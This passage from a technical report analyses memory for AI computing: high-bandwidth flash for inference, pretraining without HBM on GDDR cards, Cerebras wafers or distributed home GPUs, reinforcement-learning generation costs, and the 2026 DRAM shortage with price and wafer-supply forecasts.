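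The remedy is to fetch weights before the GPU needs them, which works because decode uses them in the same order every time. Using a 40 MB buffer that loaded weights in this order, Saxena and colleagues reached 92% of the speed of hypothetical flash with no extra delay.

SK hynix has proposed a design called H³ that combines the two memories. Each flash stack connects to the GPU through the base die of an HBM stack, so it takes up none of the scarce space along the processor's edge. The flash holds weights and shared contexts that the operator computed in advance, while HBM holds everything that changes. Blocks & Files' *SK Hynix proposes HBM and HBF hybrid for LLM inference* gives simulated results for an Nvidia B200 GPU with eight stacks of each type. Compared with HBM alone, the design produced 1.25 times as many tokens per second with a million-token context and 6.14 times as many with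 ten million. Throughput per watt rose by up to 2.69 times, and two GPUs could do a job that took 32 with HBM alone.

This test suits flash unusually well, because all the queries share one enormous cache that never changes. Saxena and colleagues also doubt H³'s method of fetching data. Their version of it reached only 43% of the ideal speed, even with a 320 MB buffer, because it loaded weights in the order they were stored rather than the order they were used. They had to fill in details that SK hynix had not published, so the company's own version may do better.

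### Why writes are the obstacle

Even the most durable flash, which stores one bit per cell, survives only about 100,000 cycles of writing and erasing. Writing is also slow, at 8 to 41 GB/s per stack in the simulations, compared with a target of 1,600 GB/s for reading. Weights avoid both problems because operators rarely rewrite them. Ma and Patterson would also store slow-changing context, such as documents or code, in flash, but not active KV caches.

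Wang and colleagues calculate that each of DeepSeek's GPUs writes 23 to 27 TB of cache a day, which a 1 TB flash device could sustain for five years. With a life of 100,000 write cycles, the device could absorb about 55 TB a day over that period. Son and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, with most of their cases far exceeding 100,000 cycles within three years.

Much of the gap depends on how much of each prompt is new. If the reference workload runs on five Rubins with eight flash stacks each, they have 20 TB of flash in total. Generating 7,000 tokens a second adds about 42 TB of cache a day, which rewrites the flash about twice and is harmless. But if every request brought a new 100,000-token prompt and received a 1,000-token answer, the system would write 50 GB/s and use up 100,000 write cycles in about 16 months. If 90% of each prompt were already stored, the flash would last about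 12 years.

Scheduling can greatly extend the life of the flash. *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving* (Yu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) simulated agent sessions with Qwen3-32B on one B200. Serving requests in order of arrival wore out the flash in 0.99 years. A better scheduler raised the estimate to 13.63 years by favouring requests whose earlier context was still in the GPU's memory and keeping 10% of the space free when admitting new ones. That estimate assumes perfectly even wear and one-bit cells. With two-bit cells that survive 10,000 cycles, it falls to 1.36 years.

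Worn-out flash also costs more to replace in an HBF stack than in an SSD. An operator can swap an SSD in minutes, but an HBF stack shares a package with the accelerator, so both must be replaced.

### What the simulations found

Nobody can buy HBF yet, so all these results come from simulators, and each team chose its own figures for the flash. *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?* (An, Li and Du, 2026) examines whether the flash would pay for itself.

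| Study | Memory on each GPU | Result compared with no HBF |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 6 HBM stacks plus 6 flash (192 GB, 0.77 TB/s each) | 2.49 times the tokens per GPU |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 HBM stack plus 5 flash | 2.00 times the tokens per GPU |
| Son and colleagues | 1 HBM stack plus 7 flash (512 GB, 1.6 TB/s each) | 1.3–4.5 times the users per GPU |
| Son and colleagues | 8 flash stacks, no HBM | 1.7–5.3 times the users per GPU |
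| Yu and colleagues | 8 HBM stacks plus 8 flash (375 GB, 1 TB/s each) | Agent sessions finish in 52–85% less time |
| Li and colleagues | Flash takes half the space of the fast memory | Requests take 2–5.5 times as long |
| An and colleagues | 2 or 4 flash stacks, added or in place of near memory | Fewer GPUs in 98 of 468 comparisons |

Much of the gain comes from the slow service that most of these teams allow. The 2.49-fold figure is for a limit of 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 tokens per second per user. Wang and colleagues compare against Nvidia's H200, which can read its full memory 34 times a second. At 10 tokens per second, the H200 runs out of capacity long before bandwidth, so extra capacity helps. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, the version with a single HBM stack fell slightly behind ordinary H200s on DeepSeek-V3.

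Read speed matters just as much in Son and colleagues' simulations. When they also modeled flash at 0.35 TB/s per stack, closer to what existing technology could deliver, it often supported fewer users than HBM4 alone. The gains from flash also shrink as the system grows. With 16 GPUs running Llama 4 Maverick, a large MoE model from Meta, on long documents, the all-flash design beat HBM4 by 4% at 50 milliseconds per token and by 15% with no speed requirement.

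Li and colleagues got poor results from a different use of flash. They used it instead of SSDs to store ordinary caches, and it displaced half of the GPU's fast memory. The most reused caches stayed in the remaining fast memory, so the flash received mostly data that was not requested again, with 1.1 to 4.9 bytes written for each byte read. Making the flash respond 3.75 times as fast changed total request time by less than 1%. H³ and the designs that add flash behind HBM avoid the loss of fast memory but need a more complicated package.

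An and colleagues found 98 cases where flash saved GPUs. It still saved money in 63 of them if each flash stack cost half as much as a GPU, and in 42 if each cost as much as a GPU. The biggest savings came from small services running huge models. DeepSeek-V3 needed 16 H200s to serve four people in short chats, but only two with flash added, or four with flash in place of some HBM. The V3 figures probably overstate the saving, since the simulation stored the model's weights at 16 bits, twice their released size.

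Flash saved no GPUs in any of the 108 comparisons that involved agents using tools, and it never raised chat throughput at 100 GPUs. When the team retested 14 GPU savings under nine less favourable or altered settings, two held up in all nine.

### Flash in the reference workload

In the next table, each Rubin has eight flash stacks at the target speed in addition to its HBM. Caches go into HBM first, then weights, and whatever doesn't fit goes into flash. The calculation assumes that the GPU reads the two memories one after the other.

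| Hardware | Data in flash | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, each GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Rubins, no flash | None | 70 | 1,400 |
| 3 Rubins with flash | Three-quarters of the weights | 36 | 1,190 |
| 2 Rubins with flash | All weights, some cache | 22 | 1,100 |
| 1 Rubin with flash | All weights, most of the cache | 10 | 1,020 |

One GPU could replace five, but each user would wait seven times as long and the output per GPU would fall by about a quarter. Flash saves GPUs here only because serving 100 users at that slower speed doesn't take five GPUs.

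A busier service gains less. Five Rubins with flash could serve about 900 users at 10 tokens per second each. Their total output of 9,000 tokens per second would be roughly 30% higher than without flash, but would require 40 extra stacks. V4.1-Flash would gain nothing because its cache is so small. One Rubin with flash could serve 1,000 users instead of the three otherwise needed, but each user would get 24 tokens per second instead of 90, and output per GPU would be a fifth lower.

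Bandwidth becomes the limit very early. Two flash stacks can hold all of V3's weights, but reading them would take 0.2 seconds per step, which would limit each user to 5 tokens per second. Matching the five Rubins' 70 tokens per second per user would take about 29 stacks for the weights alone.

Power use may lower these speeds further. Ma and Patterson expect an HBF stack to draw up to 80 watts, twice as much as HBM4, and SK hynix assumes about 160 watts in its H³ work. Li and colleagues found that a stack handling heavy writes would overheat well before reaching its peak bandwidth.

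### When HBF might arrive

SK hynix and Sandisk, the American flash company that first proposed HBF, published the first standard for it in August 2026. The standard allows up to 512 GB per stack and three speed grades from about 0.4 to 3.0 TB/s, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix, Sandisk unveil standards for high-bandwidth flash memory* (2026). The single Rubin in the table would give each user about 3 tokens per second with the slowest grade and about 17 with the fastest.

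Google and the chip designer Tenstorrent have joined the project. Nvidia, Samsung and Micron were not among the named participants, according to TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash*.

Later in August, Sandisk said it had finished designing its first HBF die and would have samples in 2027 (ServerNews' *Sandisk спроектировала первый кристалл HBF и готовит выпуск образцов в 2027 году* (2026)). It had originally promised samples of the memory in the second half of 2026 and of the first devices using it in early 2027, so HBF appears to be running late. TechRadar reports that the industry expects commercial sales between late 2027 and 2028, with large data-centre demand closer to 2030.

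HBF could bring in new suppliers, since flash makers such as Sandisk, Kioxia and Chinese firms could compete for work that now needs HBM. But SK hynix is leading the effort alongside Sandisk, which has no wafer plant of its own. Sandisk makes flash through a joint venture with Kioxia, which has stayed out of the HBF group, and ServerNews considers the venture unlikely to produce HBF wafers for Sandisk alone. Sandisk has been working with equipment suppliers on a pilot line, probably in Japan, and aims to start commercial production in 2027.

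## Pretraining a frontier model without HBM

High-bandwidth flash can hold weights that stay fixed, but pretraining changes every weight at every step. A run of two million steps would rewrite each weight 20 times as many times as even the most durable flash can survive. Pretraining therefore needs DRAM or SRAM. It doesn't necessarily need HBM, because computing speed usually limits it more than memory bandwidth does. Pretraining should therefore be easier to move off HBM than decode is, but the largest documented pretraining run without HBM used about one-fortieth of the computation used to train Meta's Llama 3 405B, a leading open model from 2024.

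### What a training step stores and moves

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model and store every layer's intermediate results, called activations. In the backward pass, they work back from the prediction errors and read the activations again to calculate a gradient for each weight, showing how that weight should change. An optimiser then combines each gradient with running averages of earlier gradients and adjusts the weight.

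A common training setup takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy and 8 for two running averages. A trillion-parameter model therefore takes 16 TB, 16 times what it needs for inference at 8 bits. The optimiser uses the master copy and the averages only once per step, so an operator can keep those 12 bytes per parameter in the server's ordinary memory. The activations, working weights and gradients have to stay close to the processor.

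Pretraining does more arithmetic per byte moved when the model's matrices are wider. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model for Arabic and English in which each layer has a matrix that turns 7,168 numbers into 57,344. Multiplying one token's numbers by this matrix takes 822 million operations but moves only 129 KB of activations at 16 bits. That is about 6,400 operations per byte, compared with the 295 needed to keep an H100 busy and roughly one in decode for a single user. The chip must also read the matrix, but only once for thousands of tokens.

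Real training falls well short of that ratio. DeepSeek-V3's experts use narrower matrices, which give about 1,600 operations per byte, and small steps such as normalising and adding do very little arithmetic per byte. Even at 1,600, an H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would move about 250 GB/s, the bandwidth of five DDR5 modules, not counting the small steps. Pretraining may leave some of an HBM chip's bandwidth unused, but it still needs fast memory beside each processor.

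No single chip can hold 16 TB, so thousands share the work and exchange data. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the usual ways of dividing the work. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and different text, and the groups average their gradients after every step. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few layers. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer, and expert parallelism spreads an MoE model's experts over many chips. Tensor and expert parallelism require exchanges inside every layer, so operators try to keep that traffic within a server, where links carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, compared with tens between servers.

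### A trillion-parameter example

Suppose a developer trains an MoE model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token, on 32 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V4-Flash. Each step covers 16 million tokens, close to the larger batches used for Jais 2. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. One step therefore takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the whole run about 10²⁵.

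The table assumes that chips sustain 40% of their rated speed and that eight groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model. The GDDR card is Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, made for workstations. The LPDDR card is hypothetical, with the memory reported for Intel's Crescent Island and the H100's ratio of 295 operations per byte of memory bandwidth.

| | H100 | GDDR card | LPDDR card |
|---|---|---|---|
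| Memory | 80 GB HBM3 | 96 GB GDDR7 | 480 GB LPDDR5X |
| Bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 0.86 TB/s |
| 16-bit operations per second | 990 trillion | 504 trillion | 254 trillion |
| Time per step on 4,096 chips | 3.0 s | 5.8 s | 11.5 s |
| Chips needed for a 3-second step | 4,096 | about 8,000 | about 16,000 |
| Memory used per chip at that size | at least 35 GB | at least 18 GB | at least 9 GB |
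| Traffic to experts, per chip | 18 GB/s | 9 GB/s | 5 GB/s |

The 4,096 H100s would finish the run in about 68 days. The GDDR card has almost the same ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed as the H100, so its memory would slow it down no more than HBM slows an H100. Each card also has enough memory capacity, since it holds only a small part of the model. The LPDDR figures are probably pessimistic, because a card with a faster processor could use bandwidth that pretraining leaves idle on an H100.

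The main drawback of training without HBM is therefore the need for more chips and a larger network to join them. Sending each token to eight experts in each of 60 layers, in both the forward and backward passes, moves at least 14 MB per token, or about 75 TB/s across the whole cluster. That total doesn't depend on the type of memory, but the GDDR cluster needs about twice as many network connections to carry it. The GDDR cards also lack NVLink, so traffic between cards in the same server has to use slower PCIe links. Avraham and colleagues note that DeepSeek designed V3 to limit how many servers each token could visit because its GPUs had reduced NVLink bandwidth.

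More chips also mean more breakdowns, and in ordinary training one failed chip stops all the others. Meta's Llama 3 405B run, on 16,384 H100s, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. GDDR cards might fail less often, since Patel and colleagues report that HBM is the leading cause of GPU failures.

GDDR compares much worse with current hardware than with the H100, which dates from 2022. Matching the memory bandwidth of one Rubin would take 11 of the GDDR cards. At 600 W each, they would draw about 6.5 kW, compared with about 2.6 kW for a Rubin and its share of the rack. A developer who can buy Rubins has little reason to build such a cluster, but one who cannot get HBM chips might accept the extra cost.

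### Streaming weights to Cerebras wafers

Cerebras keeps a model's weights outside its wafer-scale processor. According to *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), a unit called MemoryX stores the weights in DRAM and flash and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. After the backward pass, the wafer returns the gradients and MemoryX updates the weights. With this method, called weight streaming, the wafer's SRAM mainly has to hold activations.

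Memory capacity is then easy to add. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports tests with models of more than 175 billion parameters. Cerebras's newer CS-3 system supports up to 1.2 petabytes of external memory, enough for 24 trillion parameters, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

Jais 2 is the largest documented case of a model pretrained this way from scratch. Its developers, who include Cerebras, used up to 64 CS-2 systems, the generation before the CS-3. They trained it on about 2.2 trillion tokens, 624 billion of them Arabic, which implies about 9 × 10²³ operations. In their own tests, the model beat the open models they compared it with on two Arabic benchmarks and was competitive in English. They also report that 64 systems ran close to 64 times as fast as one.

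Streaming works for Jais 2 because the wafer does many operations with each weight it receives. A CS-2 has 40 GB of SRAM, according to *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025). The inputs to all 68 layers take about 8 GB for one 8,192-token sequence, so the wafer can hold about four sequences at a time. Each weight takes part in roughly 200,000 operations over a forward and backward pass on those sequences. If the weights arrive once for each pass and the gradients leave once, that is about 33,000 operations per byte moved. A wafer doing 5 quadrillion operations per second would need only about 150 GB/s of external bandwidth.

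An MoE model would need far more bandwidth. The trillion-parameter example has 14 times as many weights to stream as Jais 2 but does less arithmetic per token, because each token uses only 5% of its weights. The data streamed per operation rises 20-fold, so the same wafer would need about 3 TB/s, nearly the bandwidth of an H100's HBM. Jais 2 shows that weight streaming can pretrain a mid-sized model in which every token uses every weight, but it is weak evidence that the method would suit the MoE models that many leading developers now build.

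### Training on graphics cards over the internet

Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, used GDDR graphics cards to pretrain Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, between May and June 2026. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines joined and left the run, with about 60 connected at a time besides Pluralis's own. More than half of the contributors' cards were RTX 4090s and 5090s, and the rest also use GDDR. Pluralis's own machines averaged 504 trillion operations per second, which matches the rating of the RTX PRO 6000, another GDDR card, so the run probably used no HBM.

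The main difficulty was network speed, since the minimum connection was 200 megabits per second. Pluralis divided the model into seven stages of four to six layers, and each card held one stage. The activations for a single 4,096-token sequence would have taken more than three seconds to send from one stage to the next, so Pluralis designed the model to let them be compressed a hundredfold. Cards holding the same stage also averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, instead of exchanging all their gradients at every step.

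The run processed 500 billion tokens with 3.1 × 10²² operations. It produced 63% as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a conventional H100 cluster training a similar model. Its training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed close to that of a central reference run, which covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The reference used the same compression, so the comparison shows that unreliable home machines did little harm but doesn't test whether the compression did.

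By rated speed, the pooled cards equalled only about 40 H100s, or 25 after allowing for lower efficiency. At the same pace, the trillion-parameter run would take 34 years.

Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models suit their method better, because the arithmetic in each stage grows faster than the data passing between stages. This holds as long as each stage fits on one card. In the trillion-parameter example, one layer has about 17 billion parameters, and its working weights and gradients take 67 GB even with the optimiser's data in ordinary memory. That fits on a 96 GB workstation card but not on a 32 GB RTX 5090. Splitting a layer across several homes would bring back the traffic between experts. At 14 MB per token, a 200-megabit connection could carry fewer than two tokens per second.

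Another method reduces this traffic by giving each machine only some of the experts to train. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports using it to train a 2-billion-parameter MoE model on 16 separate L40S cards, which have 48 GB of GDDR each. The model matched a centrally trained one in quality, but it has only 1/500 as many parameters as the example.

### Chinese runs and the chips behind leading models

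China has strong reasons to train without HBM and at least one very large machine on which it could try. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) describes a Sunway supercomputer whose processors each have 96 GB of ordinary DDR4 and 307 GB/s of bandwidth. The 107,520 processors in its largest experiment had about as much combined memory bandwidth as 10,000 H100s. Researchers have tested training very large models on Sunway, but nobody appears to have released a leading model pretrained there. Each processor in China's newer LineShine supercomputer has 32 GB of HBM as well as 256 GB of DDR5, according to *CerebroSim* (2026).

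The most important uncertain case is LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. VTC News' *Chip nội địa phát triển* reports that Meituan trained it entirely on 50,000 Chinese accelerators but did not name the supplier. LongCat probably depended on HBM, because China's best-known training chips, Huawei's, carry it, but outsiders can't confirm this without knowing the supplier.

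| Model | Parameters | Training hardware | Main memory | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | 50,000 Chinese accelerators | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 16,384 H100s | HBM | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Jais 2 | 70 billion | Up to 64 Cerebras CS-2s | SRAM, with DRAM and flash outside | about 9 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | Graphics cards over the internet | GDDR | 3.1 × 10²² |

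By December 2026, no developer had published evidence of pretraining a frontier-scale model without HBM. The chips that developers of leading models have named all use HBM. Meta trained Llama 3 on Nvidia H100s, and DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, which also use HBM, as Ma and Patterson note.

VTC News reports that DeepSeek has not named the chips it used to train V4, nor has Moonshot for Kimi K3, though The Information has reported that Moonshot used Nvidia chips, including Blackwell. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips* reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, have trained specific models on Huawei chips.

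Some Chinese claims about training concern post-training, which adapts a finished model and usually takes much less computation than pretraining. A Huawei-led team said in June that it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Huawei chips (James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reports that more Chinese laboratories are also trying domestic chips for earlier stages. Neither report is evidence of training without HBM.

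### Reinforcement learning is mostly generation

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each task, and a checker or another model scores them. The developer then uses the scores to update the weights, which is the only step that resembles pretraining. The updated model writes the next batch of answers.

Generating answers during reinforcement learning is ordinary decode. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) notes that it runs on the same software that serves models to the public. *SortedRL* (2026) estimates that it can take 70% of the computing resources when answers are 16,000 tokens long.

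Three other papers give measured shares for particular models: *EfficientRollout* (2026), *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) and *History Rhymes* (2025).

| Source | Training run | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Shorter, production-style answers | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Longer reasoning | 58% |
| *EfficientRollout* | 7-billion-parameter model | 64% |
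| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 8-billion-parameter model, second stage | 81% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 30-billion-parameter MoE model, second stage | 87% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code model, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics model, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Answers up to 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |

Generation's share of the time depends mostly on the length of the answers. In the first stage of the CantoneseLLM work, generation took only 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one. Frontier developers don't publish their shares, but these are probably towards the top of the table because their models are trained to reason at length.

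These shares measure time, some of which is idle. In one step measured in *EfficientRollout*, 99% of the answers finished within 30 seconds, but the last took 123 seconds. *History Rhymes* reports that the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. Better scheduling would shrink generation's share without moving any work off HBM.

Still, a developer could run generation on separate decode hardware and keep HBM chips for the weight updates. Moving V3's 671 GB of weights over a 400-gigabit link would take only about 13 seconds, while a step of the larger CantoneseLLM model took about 15 minutes. Even flash could hold the weights. With an update every 15 minutes, flash rated for 100,000 write cycles would last nearly three years, and flash rated for 10,000 would last about three and a half months.

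Speed is a bigger problem because, in the simplest systems, the update can't start until the longest answer is complete. At the reference workload's speeds, a 16,384-token answer takes about 4 minutes on Rubins and 25 on Qualcomm's LPDDR cards. Some systems avoid the wait by training on answers from a slightly older version of the model, but they then have to limit or correct for the mismatch between versions. SRAM chips are fast, so they could finish the few long answers that remain at the end of a step, when batches are small and GPUs are inefficient.

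Accuracy matters more here than in a public service because the update uses the probability the model gave each token when it wrote the answer. Gholipour and colleagues warn that the generating and training systems can calculate different probabilities from identical weights, which distorts the update. Using different chips, number formats or compressed caches for generation could increase the difference.

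Contrary to what these figures would suggest, Jais 2's developers pretrained the model on wafers without HBM, then ran the last stage of reinforcement learning on Nvidia's A100s and H100s, which have it.

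## The 2026 memory shortage and the forecasts to 2030

Moving AI work off HBM eases the memory shortage only if the replacement takes less factory capacity. HBM, GDDR, LPDDR and DDR are all made from DRAM wafers from the same factories, most of which belong to Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. A wafer used for HBM can't be used for server or phone memory, so in 2026 a shortage that began with AI chips spread to nearly everything that uses DRAM.

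### HBM's share of the wafers

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, puts HBM at 18% of the three companies' DRAM wafers at the end of 2025, 22% at the end of 2026 and about 30% at the end of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：DRAM供不應求！供應商握HBM定價主導權 估明年合約價倍數上漲* (2026). HBM's share of the bits is much smaller, at 8% in 2025, 9% in 2026 and about 13% in 2027. In 2026, 22% of the wafers yield 9% of the bits and the other 78% yield 91%, so an ordinary wafer holds about 2.9 times as many bits as an HBM wafer. The true ratio may be a little lower, because 22% is a year-end figure and HBM's share of wafers was rising.

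Other sources give similar ratios. Micron's June 2024 figure for HBM3E compared with DDR5 was about three, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) gives three to four. The calculations below use three. The lower density of HBM dies explains a factor of about 1.85, and defective dies and failed stacks probably explain most of the rest.

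HBM demand grew in 2026 mainly because cloud companies increased the HBM in their own AI chips from 96 or 192 GB per chip to 216 or 288 GB. Demand for ordinary DRAM rose at the same time because AI agents created more work for general-purpose servers.

Estimates of the DRAM shortage differ widely. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) puts supply only 1% to 2% below demand in 2026, with a wider gap in 2027. Herald Business' *Surging demand and CXMT's explosive rise* cites forecasts from the research firm Omdia and the bank JPMorgan that demand will grow 32.5% in 2026 and 34.4% in 2027, while supply grows about 22% a year. If supply had matched demand in 2025, these growth rates would put demand about 9% above supply in 2026 and nearly 20% above it in 2027. TrendForce's estimate may be lower because it measures the shortage after high prices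 have driven some buyers away.

### Prices by quarter

Contract prices for ordinary DRAM began rising steeply in the second half of 2025. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) reports the steepest increases for 2026. TrendForce's own figures are lower in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：第2季DRAM產業營收季增59.5% 供給擴張仍不及需求成長* (2026) and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The third-quarter revenue figure comes from MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026).

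| Quarter | Price rise, TrendForce forecast | Price rise, IT之家 | Revenue from all DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2026 | – | about 80% | $154.7 billion (+59.5%) |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | about 40% | $192.6 billion (+24.5%) |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | about 20% | – |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% | – | – |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% | – | – |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | – | – |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | – | – |

The 40% figure can't apply to the whole market, since revenue rose by only 24.5% that quarter and TrendForce expected shipments to grow slightly. It may apply to buyers without long-term contracts. Such contracts limit the price of almost half of purchased memory, according to MegaObzor.

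HBM missed most of this rise because its makers negotiate prices once a year. In the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of DDR5 server memory began to earn more than a wafer of HBM. The makers are now raising HBM prices to catch up. Sean reports TrendForce's forecast that the average HBM price will rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027, or from about $13 to $30 per gigabyte. IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026) gives a forecast for HBM4 alone of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, up from $2.05. The 288 GB of HBM4 on a Rubin GPU would then cost $6,900 to $12,700, up from $4,700.

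Makers want so much more for HBM because a wafer yields only about a third as many gigabits of it as of ordinary DRAM. HBM at $1.67 per gigabit therefore earns as much per wafer as ordinary DRAM at 56 cents. Ordinary DRAM passed 56 cents in the first quarter, and the later increases imply at least $1.25 by the end of the year, even with TrendForce's lower figures. To earn as much per wafer, HBM would then have to sell for three times that, or $3.75, almost exactly the price TrendForce expects for 2027. This rough calculation suggests that the 2027 price would only make the two products equally attractive to a factory.

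HBM's usual price premium over ordinary DRAM nearly disappeared in late 2026. A gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, such as DDR5, cost at least $10, compared with about $13 for HBM. If LPDDR5X costs about the same as DDR5, the 480 GB on Intel's Crescent Island would cost about $4,800, but the whole card could cost no more than $3,500 and still match Rubin's cost per token. Qualcomm's AI200 would carry about $7,700 of memory, well within the $30,000 that card could cost and still match Rubin. Higher HBM prices will help such cards compete in 2027, but only slightly, because they add $2,200 to $8,000 per Rubin, at most about a tenth of the GPU's installed cost.

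These figures are forecasts and asking prices. The Tribune's *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) reports that Samsung proposed a price in the mid-to-high $4 range for HBM4, but the company has not confirmed any terms.

### Servers come first

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total capital spending will be 50% higher. If total spending in 2026 is 100, memory spending would rise from 47 to 102 and all other spending would fall from 53 to 48. A fall in spending on processors, buildings and power equipment is hard to reconcile with the growth in AI servers that TrendForce also expects. Herald Business reports lower estimates from Deloitte, of 30% and 36%.

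Phone and PC makers can't outbid cloud companies. 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* (2026) reports that smartphone production is shrinking as stocks of cheap memory run out, and that memory makers are still moving capacity from phones to servers. PC makers could get less DRAM in 2027 than in 2026. The shift to servers also limits GDDR7 output, although AI chips now account for most of the growth in demand for it.

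### How many wafers substitution frees

The five Rubin GPUs in the reference workload carry 1.44 TB of HBM and read it at 96 TB/s. The table shows how many wafers other memories would need, with the wafers for that HBM set at 100. The figures are based on LPDDR and GDDR holding three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, which is probably too high for GDDR.

| Replacement | Memory needed | Wafers (HBM = 100) | Effect on wafer supply |
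|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5, equal capacity | 1.44 TB | 33 | Frees 67 |
| LPDDR5, equal bandwidth | 30 TB | about 700 | Takes 600 more |
| GDDR7, equal bandwidth | 1.5 TB | about 35 | Frees 65 |

With the faster LPDDR5X in modules of the same size, the second row would fall to about 420 wafers, still more than four times as many as the HBM requires.

LPDDR therefore eases the shortage only when a job needs capacity much more than speed. The same wafers could make either 1.44 TB of HBM or 4.3 TB of LPDDR5. That much LPDDR5 can be read at about 14 TB/s, enough to give each of the 100 users 10 tokens per second. LPDDR5 uses fewer wafers than HBM below that speed and more above it. LPDDR5X raises the threshold to about 17 tokens per second. Moving paused conversations to LPDDR saves wafers.

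GDDR takes fewer wafers than high-bandwidth memory even at equal bandwidth, though the workload would need hundreds of chips. GDDR also looks good for pretraining. In the trillion-parameter example, 8,000 workstation cards hold 2.3 times as much memory as the 4,096 H100s they replace, but take about 22% fewer wafers.

Small changes in HBM use could matter to the whole market. If buyers replaced a tenth of all HBM in 2026 with LPDDR of equal capacity, they would free about 1.5% of the three companies' DRAM wafers, close to TrendForce's estimate of the entire shortfall. If they needed equal bandwidth, they would use 13% more wafers. The factories could switch fairly easily because, as Patel and colleagues explain, an HBM line is mainly an ordinary DRAM line with extra tools for through-silicon vias and for the bumps that join dies.

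Using less HBM frees the most wafers because nothing has to replace it. 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026) reports that chip designers are considering stacks of eight DRAM dies for 2027 instead of twelve. TrendForce attributes this to scarce HBM and rising system costs, not to weaker demand for computing. Nvidia is reportedly weighing the change for Rubin Ultra, its next large GPU, which would let the same number of dies supply 50% more GPUs.

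A shorter HBM stack holds less memory but has just as many data lines. If Rubin Ultra goes from 384 GB to 256 GB, the reference workload would need six GPUs instead of four, with the same total HBM and 50% more total bandwidth. Shorter stacks cost more per gigabit because each still needs a base die, and fewer DRAM dies share its cost. TrendForce expects the increase to be 10% to 20%.

### Nvidia's demand for LPDDR

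Nvidia's Rubin systems also use a great deal of LPDDR. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs carries 20.7 TB of HBM4, and its 36 Vera processors can each have up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X, or 54 TB in total. If HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity per bit as LPDDR, the LPDDR in a fully equipped rack takes about 87% as many wafers as the HBM. The rack therefore needs almost twice as much DRAM wafer capacity as its HBM alone.

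A million Rubins in such racks would need 750 million GB of LPDDR. Nvidia's actual purchases depend on how many systems it ships and how much memory customers order with them. TrendForce expects SOCAMM, a plug-in LPDDR module for servers, to help increase memory per server in 2027.

### Flash and SRAM

Flash and SRAM come from other production lines, so moving data to them relieves the DRAM shortage more directly. SRAM uses logic wafers, which are also scarce, but flash looks easier to buy in 2027. In November, TrendForce forecast an oversupply of flash and falling prices, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦下修2027年記憶體產值預估 NAND價格轉跌、DRAM漲幅收斂* (2026). Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders for data-centre SSDs because they couldn't get enough GPUs.

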